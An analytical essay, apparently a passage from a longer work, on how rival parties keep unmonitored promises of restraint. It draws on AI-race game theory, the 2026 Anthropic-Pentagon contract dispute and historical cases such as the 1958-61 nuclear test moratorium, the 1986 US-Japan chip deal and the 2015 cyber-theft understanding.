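Nobody has measured these payoffs for an AI company, and researchers who model AI races mostly use illustrative numbers. Their models are more useful for identifying which assumptions determine the result.

One basic disagreement is over whether mutual restraint is better for both sides. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a company receives a payoff of 2.4 in each round if it alone is reckless, 2 if both companies are reckless, 1 if both are careful, and 0.6 if it alone is careful. Because two reckless companies do better in each round than two careful ones, the game is a Deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The threat of retaliation doesn't deter recklessness in such a game, because retaliation leads to mutual recklessness, which both companies prefer to mutual restraint.

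Over the whole race, two companies that always play safe can each expect a total of 59. Two that never do can each expect 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping a failure that wipes out all their earnings. Restraint is therefore better for both only if the chance of that failure is above about 13%. An executive who puts it at 5% and one who puts it at 20% will disagree about whether mutual restraint benefits them, and monitoring will not resolve that disagreement.

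Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also find that restraint depends on danger. After the 2026 calls to pace frontier development, they asked whether profit-seeking companies could do so without government help. In their model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed g. Once the leading company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β.

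The two companies can keep to the speed of safety research only if the disaster rate they would face by racing is at least (1−g)(α−β). If that rate is above (1−g)α, a race in which both always go at full speed is not stable, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival did not. In one example, Fudenberg and Koh use α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the two thresholds at 0.5 and 1. Between the thresholds, racing and restraint are both stable, so which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds, which makes restraint easier.

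They first assume that each company sees the other's progress immediately. Then, at levels of risk where racing remains a credible threat, restraint can last if and only if both companies prefer it to a race. This fits the simpler condition above, where almost any R greater than P is enough if rounds are very short and detection is certain.

But real developers use new models internally before releasing them. When Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before rivals can see a new model, a company can race in secret during the delay and build a lead. Its rival then races too, but never catches up because both have the same top speed. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint fails if the delay is too long. They suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, follow their internal work. At high levels of risk, restraint survives any delay, but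 only because each company would hold back whatever the other did, which is hardly an agreement by Lipson's test.

Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), reaches a less hopeful conclusion about poor monitoring. In its model, a company that stops cannot start again. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each company wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If they cannot observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going, hoping the other will stop first.

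*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race between companies that lasts at least five rounds and then ends with probability 0.2 after each round, for an average of nine rounds. That probability matches the h = 0.2 used above for the chance that the contest ends, but it is a rule of the game, not a forecast. If a round lasted three months, an h of 0.2 would mean a 59% chance that the contest ends within a year, which is very high. An h of 0.05 would mean about a 19% chance, and a promise with δ = 0.9 and q = 0.25 would still be kept.

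The chance of detection, q, probably varies most from one promise to another. Customers and rivals can test a public model on the day of its release, so q is close to 1 for a promise not to sell a certain capability openly. It may be close to zero for a promise not to train a model with that capability, unless outsiders can see inside the company. Two companies could therefore keep the first promise for years and break the second within months, even if they value the future just as much throughout.

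### Whether a decisive lead makes it a single round

All of this assumes that a cheated party can retaliate later. Some people think the winner of an AI race could prevent retaliation. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy". The losers could then no longer threaten to retaliate, and the repeated game would become the single round in which both sides defect.

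If the parties knew which round was the last, cooperation would certainly break down. Nothing deters cheating in the last round, so restraint in the round before it earns no reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An uncertain ending is less harmful and only lowers δ, as h does. But the calculation with h assumes that cheating does not affect who wins, and in an AI race the main reason to cheat is to win.

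This objection is strong even if nobody can be sure of winning. In the example, with δ = 0.9 and q = 0.25, a company that defects once has an expected loss of 4.5 and an immediate gain of 2, so keeping its promise is better by 2.5. Suppose continued restraint is worth 30 in total and victory is worth 100 more. The company will then break its promise if defecting raises its chance of victory by more than 2.5 percentage points.

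The same sum has to include the danger. If defecting also added one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cost the company 250, the extra risk would cancel those 2.5 points. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show that a large enough danger can make restraint rational even without later rounds. In their model, two states each choose once between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They find four possible situations:

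- *Safe harmony*: catastrophe would be so costly that both states pause.
- *Trust*: both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each fears that the other will race.
- *Subversion*: the leader pauses, and the laggard races to overtake it.
- *Preemption*: both race, because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe.

In the trust situation, the states need assurance about each other's plans more than they need a threat of punishment. Preemption is most likely when they are almost level and a small burst of speed could decide the race. A mutual pause is more feasible when the winner would gain a smaller advantage.

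Roussel and colleagues also argue that a pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous, citing expert statements, government actions and opinion polls. The statements and polls show little about how the officials who would make the decision weigh catastrophe against defeat, and even a government that acts on the danger may fear defeat more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that states may also overestimate what they would gain from winning, and that a state that races makes its rivals more likely to race. Good sense may not prevent a race, however, because in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, companies race when the market is large enough, even though they expect to lose by reaching AGI.

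A lead turns a repeated game into a single round only if the defector can use it to gain lasting control before rivals notice and respond. If that takes two years and rivals notice within three months, they still have time to speed up their own work, cut off supplies or form a coalition. They won't have that time if the decisive step takes a few weeks inside a closed laboratory. Parties worried about this would do better to limit earlier steps, which they can still detect and respond to, than to rely on a promise about the last one.

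## How clearly a red line must be drawn: military use of AI and the 1986 chip agreement

A party can punish a breach only if it can recognise one. Suppose two companies promise not to release "dangerous" models, and one then releases a model that it considers safe but the other considers dangerous. The second company will retaliate, even though the first believes it kept its word. Vague wording produces false alarms like those in the model described earlier, and it also gives a real cheat an excuse.

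### Why "none" is easier to keep than "only a little"

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate when they cannot talk. He asked a group of people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if the two had not agreed on a place or time. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Other places would have worked as well, but each person expected the other to think of the booth. Schelling called such a choice a *focal point*. In a dispute, a focal point is a line the parties settle on without negotiating because each expects the other to see it as the natural one.

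Schelling used the idea to explain why the European armies of the Second World War did not use poison gas against each other. "No gas" was a complete rule, whereas a rule that allowed some gas would have had to specify how much, where and against whom, and enemies who were not talking could hardly have arrived at the same terms. Some other limit might have been fairer, but neither side could have expected the other to guess it.

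A limit of zero also makes the first breach obvious, whereas under a rule of "only a little", each small increase looks much like the last. But a simple rule was not enough to prevent the use of gas. Japan used it in China, whose army could not respond in kind. Britain and Germany, by contrast, each had stocks that the other feared, and the fear of retaliation gave both a reason to keep to the clear limit that the rule set.

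Parties often can't set a red line at "none" because they already do a little of the activity and value it. Armies already use partly autonomous weapons, and intelligence agencies already handle some data about their own citizens. A limit on either therefore has to separate acceptable from unacceptable uses.

### Acts, capabilities and purposes

A red line can prohibit an act, such as letting a machine decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The American and Chinese leaders ruled this out in 2024. A single launch without a human decision would clearly break the rule, but it is less clear how the rule applies to an AI system that advises the human.

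A line can also apply to a model's abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025), for example, requires stronger safeguards once a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Testers can look for such an ability before anyone misuses it. But ability increases gradually, test results depend on how hard the testers try, and honest laboratories may disagree about what counts as "meaningful".

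Red lines that depend on the purpose of a use are the hardest to check. An analyst can have a model run much the same search of phone location records to find a kidnapped child or to identify everyone who attended a protest. To tell the two uses apart, an outsider has to know why the analyst ran the search and what happened to the results, but can't see either on a classified network.

### What Anthropic refused

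In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over two red lines: a ban on mass surveillance of Americans and a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The surveillance ban is mostly about purpose, and the weapons ban is mostly about an act. Both are also matters of degree, because the parties have to decide how much surveillance is "mass" and how little human involvement makes a weapon "fully" autonomous.

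American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company relaxed its usual rules for them and allowed offensive cyber operations, but its terms for the Pentagon always prohibited these two uses. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). While the prohibitions were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. The prohibitions were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not directly see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

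In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, required similar wording in the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft terms by email with Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, from December to March.

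The company gave a different reason for each line. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle. He pointed out that the government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He opposed fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement, mainly because he considered current models too unreliable. He thought such weapons might become critical to national defence, so this line could move as the technology improved.

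Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation, that the department could not see inside the model, and that the company had become hostile in the press. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Media reports linked that operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

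Michael charged that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. According to his later account, the company's leaders said at a December meeting that the military would have to call them in real time to request an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policies. But if Michael's account is right, the offer of exceptions, which was probably a concession, gave the Pentagon its best argument. Unlike a flat prohibition, which requires no decision from the company during an operation, granting exceptions in real time gives the company something close to a veto.

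Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied in his statement that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. One senior official had already told a reporter that the government would make Anthropic "pay a price", according to Scientific American.

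Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

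Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws with slightly different wording, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. One law, Section 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. The other, a 2018 supply chain law, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on Section 3252. She found that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that officials had punished the company for criticising them and had not first given it a fair chance to respond. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Lin blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the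 government would probably appeal.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). He accepted that Anthropic meant well, but noted that the company trains restrictions into each new version of Claude and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deliberate subversion and deception, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms.

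The rulings are compatible on the statutes, since the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but they conflict on why the government acted. The majority noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025 without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term. Law professor Eugene Volokh quotes this passage in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

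The sequence supports the majority's view of what triggered the break. It does less to explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on civilian work, or why Michael's memorandum listed the company's conduct in the press as a source of risk. The government also kept working with Anthropic while treating it as a threat. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency began using the company's Mythos model in April, two months before the government placed export controls on the company.

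On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expected the full court to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

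### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump banned Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scores. It also quotes some of the contract's wording, which is narrower than the list.

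Google has not published its classified agreement. The news site The Information reported in April 2026 that it allows "any lawful government purpose" and states that the system "should not be used for" either of the two disputed uses without appropriate human oversight. The site also reported that Google had agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request and had no right to veto lawful operations.

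| | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Technical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier terms | No mass surveillance | No lethal autonomous warfare | Training built into the model, but no view of how the military used it |
| OpenAI, as amended on 2 March | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI runs the model and its filters in the cloud |
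| Google, as reported | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance without appropriate oversight | "Should not be used for" such weapons without appropriate oversight | Google adjusts its filters on request |

OpenAI's weapons clause applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban such weapons. Under that wording, a weapon could select its own targets after a commander has approved its use. On paper, OpenAI's clause may forbid little that the Pentagon's own rules allow.

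OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the model. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device itself, while the agreement covers only cloud use. This obstacle does not depend on how anyone reads the contract, but a drone with a reliable data link might be able to take instructions from a model in the cloud.

The first version of the surveillance clause barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". That wording arguably left the government free to analyse records bought from data brokers, the example Amodei had used. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on deliberate tracking that expressly covers such records. The new text still applies only to "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, so the parties could disagree about whether it covers information on Americans that the military collects while pursuing a foreign target.

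OpenAI also wrote that its contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so that later changes could not loosen the limits. The passages it published give a date only for Directive 3000.09. The rest of the contract may fix the other rules in the same way, but outsiders cannot check. They also cannot see how the contract defines its terms, which clause prevails if two conflict, who settles disputes or whether there are secret exceptions. They cannot tell whether OpenAI won protections that the Pentagon had refused Anthropic or accepted terms that Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI wrote that it did not know why Anthropic had failed to reach the same deal.

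### Who should draw the line

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected leaders and the officers under them answer for military decisions, while a software supplier does not. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work. If every supplier set its own moral limits, commanders would have to remember during a battle which model refuses what. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, raised the reliability problem in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), objecting to the uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

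Anthropic's best argument is that a seller may decline work it considers wrong or unsafe if it says so in advance. Anthropic knows how its models fail, and the law on surveillance predates software that can assemble a file on everyone. The phrase "all lawful uses" lets the government move the line, because the government writes the policies, interprets the law, often in secret, and can change both. This weakens the phrase as a focal point, though it may seem a natural one because neither party has to invent it. Anthropic also denied wanting any part in operational decisions and said its exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas".

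The Pentagon's argument works well against a supplier that makes up its mind during an operation, but less well against a fixed limit in a signed contract, because officers can plan around that limit or buy another product. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made a similar point in court, saying the government could simply not buy the model if it did not meet the government's needs. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers, which is a good reason to end the contract but does little to justify treating the company as a saboteur. Congress could settle the matter by writing the limits into law, which would answer both the Pentagon's complaint about unelected executives and Amodei's complaint that the law is out of date.

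### "Slightly above 20 percent"

The United States and Japan had a similar quarrel over loose wording in the 1980s. American chip makers complained that Japanese companies sold memory chips abroad below cost and that Japanese manufacturers rarely bought foreign chips. Foreign companies had roughly a tenth of the Japanese market. In September 1986 the two governments signed an agreement. Japan promised to help prevent below-cost sales and to encourage purchases of foreign chips, and the United States suspended its trade cases.

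The public text contained no market-share target. The number was in a confidential *side letter*, a separate document that adds terms to a public agreement. The economist Douglas Irwin reproduced the key passage in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (1996). In the letter, Japan's government "recognizes the U.S. semiconductor industry's expectation" that foreign companies' sales will grow to "at least slightly above 20 percent of the Japanese market in five years". It also "considers that this can be realized and welcomes its realization". Under the letter, the outcome depends on competition, the sellers' and buyers' efforts, and the efforts of both governments.

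In this passage, Japan recognises the American industry's expectation, thinks it achievable and would be pleased to see it met, but nobody promises that it will be. American officials nevertheless treated the 20 per cent as a commitment. Japanese officials considered it a forecast and said that a government could not order private companies to buy foreign chips.

The disagreement surfaced within months. In April 1987 President Reagan imposed tariffs of 100 per cent on about $300 million worth of Japanese goods, including some computers, televisions and power tools. He said Japanese firms were still selling chips cheaply in other countries and foreign firms had poor access to the Japanese market. Later that year he lifted the tariffs imposed over cheap sales, but those tied to market access, on about $165 million worth of goods, stayed until 1991. The letter gave Japan five years and set no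 interim targets, so Washington was punishing slow progress more than four years before the deadline.

The foreign share was about 14 per cent when the five years ended in 1991. The two governments then made a new, public agreement that gave the end of 1992 as the date for reaching 20 per cent, and stated that the figure was not a guarantee, a ceiling or a floor. The share reached 20.2 per cent in the last quarter of 1992, was lower for much of 1993 and passed 25 per cent by the middle of the decade. American pressure probably helped, since Japan's trade ministry urged companies to buy foreign chips. But demand was also shifting towards personal computers, which used American processors, and the foreign total included a growing number of Korean memory chips.

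At signing, the vague wording let American negotiators give their industry a number and let Japanese negotiators say that they had conceded no quota. Precise wording might have prevented any deal, because Japan would probably have refused a guarantee and the American industry would have rejected a mere statement of hope. Because the text was secret, critics in either country could not check the two accounts against it.

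The United States later could not easily justify its tariffs by citing a letter it had agreed to keep confidential, and Japan faced penalties for missing a target it said it had never accepted. The experience also made Japanese officials wary of numerical targets in general. When the Clinton administration sought numerical measures of progress for cars and other goods in 1993 and 1994, they refused and cited the chip agreement as the reason.

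The chip dispute at least concerned something both governments could count every quarter. If OpenAI and the Pentagon ever disagree about what "intentional" surveillance means, they will be arguing over classified work, and the public may not learn about it.

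## Checking restraint without inspectors: nuclear tests, tactical weapons and cyber theft

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive dust that other countries can collect, so a government that has promised not to test there can't easily cheat. A deep underground explosion is harder to identify because it can be mistaken for an earthquake. This difference shaped the first long pause in nuclear testing, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union kept from November 1958 to August 1961 without a treaty or inspectors.

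### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The pause rested on separate public declarations. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. Both continued testing, and the Soviet government complained about this in a statement to the United Nations. But President Eisenhower and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan agreed with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to have scientists from both sides study whether anyone could detect a violation.

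The scientists who met in Geneva that summer concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). Their report left open who would staff the posts and who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified a visit. Nobody built the network, so each government had to rely on its own instruments outside the other's territory.

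The next day, in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) promised to withhold American tests for one year from the start of negotiations, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". He said he would renew the pause each year if an inspection system was working and arms control talks were making progress. All three governments hurried through a last round of tests in September and October, and the negotiations opened on 31 October.

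The Soviet Union exploded two more devices in the first days of November, and the United States detected them. *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (Eisenhower, 1958) made this public on 7 November. Eisenhower considered the United States released from its offer but chose not to resume testing for the time being, and the Soviet tests stopped. If he had followed a grim trigger strategy, which permanently ends cooperation after one violation, the moratorium would have ended in its first week. Because he held back, it lasted almost three years.

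The promises then became weaker. In August 1959 Washington extended its pause to the end of the year, and London followed. Time magazine reported that the Soviet Union announced the next day that it would not test again until somebody else did. On 29 December Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, declared the United States free to resume testing from January 1960 but promised to announce any resumption in advance. France, which had made no promise, exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960 and three more by April 1961.

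The declarations also never defined what counted as a test. Eisenhower had reserved the right to "laboratory-type experimentation", and scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory used the pause to study whether a bomb might go off by accident. Some of their experiments released a slight amount of fission energy, according to Thorn and Westervelt's *Hydronuclear Experiments*. Foreign seismometers could not have detected these experiments, and a Soviet official who learned of them might fairly have called them very small nuclear tests.

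On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and did so two days later. It cited the tests by France, an American ally. That explains little, because the Soviet pause had continued for a year and a half after the first French test. Burr and Montford point instead to pressure on Khrushchev from his own military. The preparations had also begun well before the announcement. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament* records that Herbert Scoville, a CIA scientist, told an American meeting that the Soviets had probably been arranging the logistics since the spring and had worked vigorously on new designs since 1958.

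On 5 September 1961, Kennedy ordered underground tests to resume but kept open for four more days an offer to ban all tests that produced fallout (Kennedy, 1961, *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*). American underground tests began in mid-September, but Kennedy held off testing in the atmosphere until the following spring. The United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

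The Soviet Union ended the moratorium by openly resuming tests in September 1961, after months of preparation that the United States could not clearly see. The list of Soviet tests that Russia published in 1996 shows none between November 1958 and that month, so secret cheating was not the cause. In the detection formula given earlier, *q* was close to 1 for a large atmospheric test and far lower for preparing one.

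### What an inspector would have seen

While the moratorium lasted, and for two years afterwards, diplomats tried to turn it into a permanent ban on all tests. They could not agree on how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the sites of unexplained tremors. American officials at first wanted 20 visits, enough to sample a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory. They later thought eight to ten would deter cheating, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. The Soviet government usually offered three, and for a time none.

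Khrushchev hated the idea of having any inspectors on Soviet soil, which helps explain why the two governments didn't split a gap that looks bridgeable. He wrote in his memoirs that "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He had reason to worry. Burr and Montford note that Eisenhower saw inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society to "qualified observers".

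*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) builds a general theory on this problem. They argue that fear of secret cheating can't by itself explain why rivals fail to limit their weapons, because a government can always prove its compliance by letting the other side look. But someone who checks a base for banned weapons also learns about the permitted ones and how to attack them. Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal.

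In their model, state B can try to build a weapon in each period while state A watches. With slightly simplified notation, a deal can deter B from cheating secretly if:

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

- *S* is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, and so the most that A can offer B as a reward for complying.
- *G* is how much better off B would be with the weapon than if A caught and punished it.
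- *k* is the cost of one attempt, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds within the period.
- τ is the chance that A notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- δ is the weight on the next period, as before.

The left-hand side is the reward that B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right-hand side is its expected gain. A side has to watch its rival more closely when the rival can build something faster. Suppose δ = 0.9, S = 2, G = 5 and k = 0.1. If B has a 10 per cent chance of success per period, A must notice about 10 per cent of the unfinished attempts. If B's chance doubles to 20 per cent and nothing else changes, A must notice about 31 per cent.

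Sometimes state A's own satellites and spies reveal enough to deter state B from cheating, and the two can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. Otherwise B has to open up, and greater openness may also improve A's prospects in a war. An open deal is possible only if the least openness that would deter B from cheating is no more than B can safely allow. If opening up revealed nothing else of military value, the states could always find a deal, however tempting cheating was.

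The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 fits the theory well. After Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev exchanged secret messages, their governments banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each could check compliance from outside the others' territory. They left out underground tests, which the Americans wanted inspectors to verify. The treaty ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests and the fallout they produced, though France and China kept testing in the atmosphere for years. But it also made underground testing routine, and weapons development continued through those tests.

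Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern elsewhere. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards, but could not agree to limit aircraft, because any factory that made airliners could switch to making bombers. Britain opposed inspections partly to hide that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors most often at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. American officials took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, but it no longer had any.

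The most hopeful case for the theory is the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The negotiators settled for narrower visits and a sensor at one production plant. The sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

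The evidence on motives is strong where internal records survive, such as the papers of the British Admiralty and recordings of Saddam's meetings. Coe and Vaynman also point out that the arms races they studied make up almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the arming better monitoring could have prevented. Better monitoring would not have answered the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, who argued in April 1963 that only an energetic test programme could keep the United States ahead. The basic model also leaves out false alarms, although the risk of mistaking an earthquake for a bomb was a large part of the difficulty in the Geneva talks.

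### Tactical nuclear weapons after 1991

In the autumn of 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union made unmonitored pledges about their tactical nuclear weapons, the artillery shells, mines and short-range missiles meant for use on a battlefield. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and American officials worried that Moscow might lose control of these weapons. On 27 September President George H.W. Bush announced on television what the United States would do with its own. He said it would act whatever the Soviet response, but invited Mikhail Gorbachev to take similar steps. Gorbachev responded with Soviet pledges eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992. The American and Russian pledges became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

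The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* lists the pledges. Bush promised to bring home and destroy all ground-launched short-range weapons and, under "normal circumstances", to keep tactical weapons off ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, mines and warheads for tactical missiles, and to move naval and air defence warheads into central storage. Yeltsin added that Russia would eliminate a third of its sea-based tactical weapons and half of its air defence warheads, and halve its stock of tactical weapons for aircraft.

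Few treaties have moved as many warheads as quickly as the tactical weapons withdrawals of the early 1990s. The United States had nearly 5,000 tactical weapons overseas in 1991. It finished its withdrawals in 1992, and in 2003 it finished destroying weapons that included about 2,000 artillery shells and short-range missiles. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had sent the Soviet tactical weapons on their territory to Russia by July 1992.

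What Russia destroyed is less certain. The speeches set no baseline, did not define what counted as eliminating a warhead and gave neither side the right to inspect. Estimates of the Soviet arsenal in 1991 ranged from 12,000 to nearly 21,700 tactical weapons. Russia's foreign ministry said in 2018 that the country had cut its stock by 75 per cent, which would leave 3,000 on the lowest estimate and about 5,400 on the highest. The Arms Control Association put the stock at roughly 1,850 in 2017, so the cuts were probably very large whichever 1991 estimate is used.

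By 2020 American officials believed that Russia had probably made the reductions it declared, except that it was keeping the ground-force warheads that Gorbachev and Yeltsin had promised to eliminate. They based this on their own intelligence and on Russian officers' public remarks. Satellites are of limited use because the Iskander, a Russian short-range missile, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

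Most of the cuts were easy because both governments wanted them anyway. Bush would have acted alone, and Moscow had good reason to pull warheads out of republics that were about to become foreign countries. Russia fell short where its interests changed. In 2008 the head of its general staff described tactical weapons as a counterweight to NATO's large conventional forces, and a year earlier another general had cited nuclear-armed neighbours to the south. Lipson's test for a bargain is whether each side gave something up in return for the other's restraint. By that test, only part of the 1991 exchange was a bargain, and Russia seems to have abandoned some of that part.

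The initiatives provided for no inspectors and no process for settling complaints, and the two countries have never negotiated a further limit on these weapons. Vladimir Putin has said that Russia has deployed some of them in Belarus, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). If so, Russia's 2005 assurance that all of them were on its own territory no longer holds. Yet Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) find that a large increase in Russia's arsenal of these weapons, which the Pentagon predicted five years earlier, has not happened so far.

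### The 2015 understanding on commercial cyber theft

Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships because they are not large physical objects that a spy can tell apart from civilian ones. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping tried to limit only one use of hacking.

American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers stole their designs and business plans. In the summer of 2015 the Obama administration prepared sanctions against Chinese companies that had profited from the theft, and let this be known before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Xi sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate. On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". They also set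 up regular ministerial talks on cybercrime and a hotline. The United States held back the sanctions.

The understanding did not cover ordinary espionage. China could still steal fighter jet plans for its air force, but it could not pass them to an airliner manufacturer. Like the surveillance terms in the Pentagon's AI contracts, the limit depended on purpose, and an investigator who finds a break-in at an aerospace company usually can't see who reads the stolen files. The United States also agreed not to steal secrets for its companies, which it said it did not do anyway.

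Much of the evidence on compliance came from private security companies. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the American firm FireEye reviewed 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. It counted 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them into networks in the United States. The monthly number had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years.

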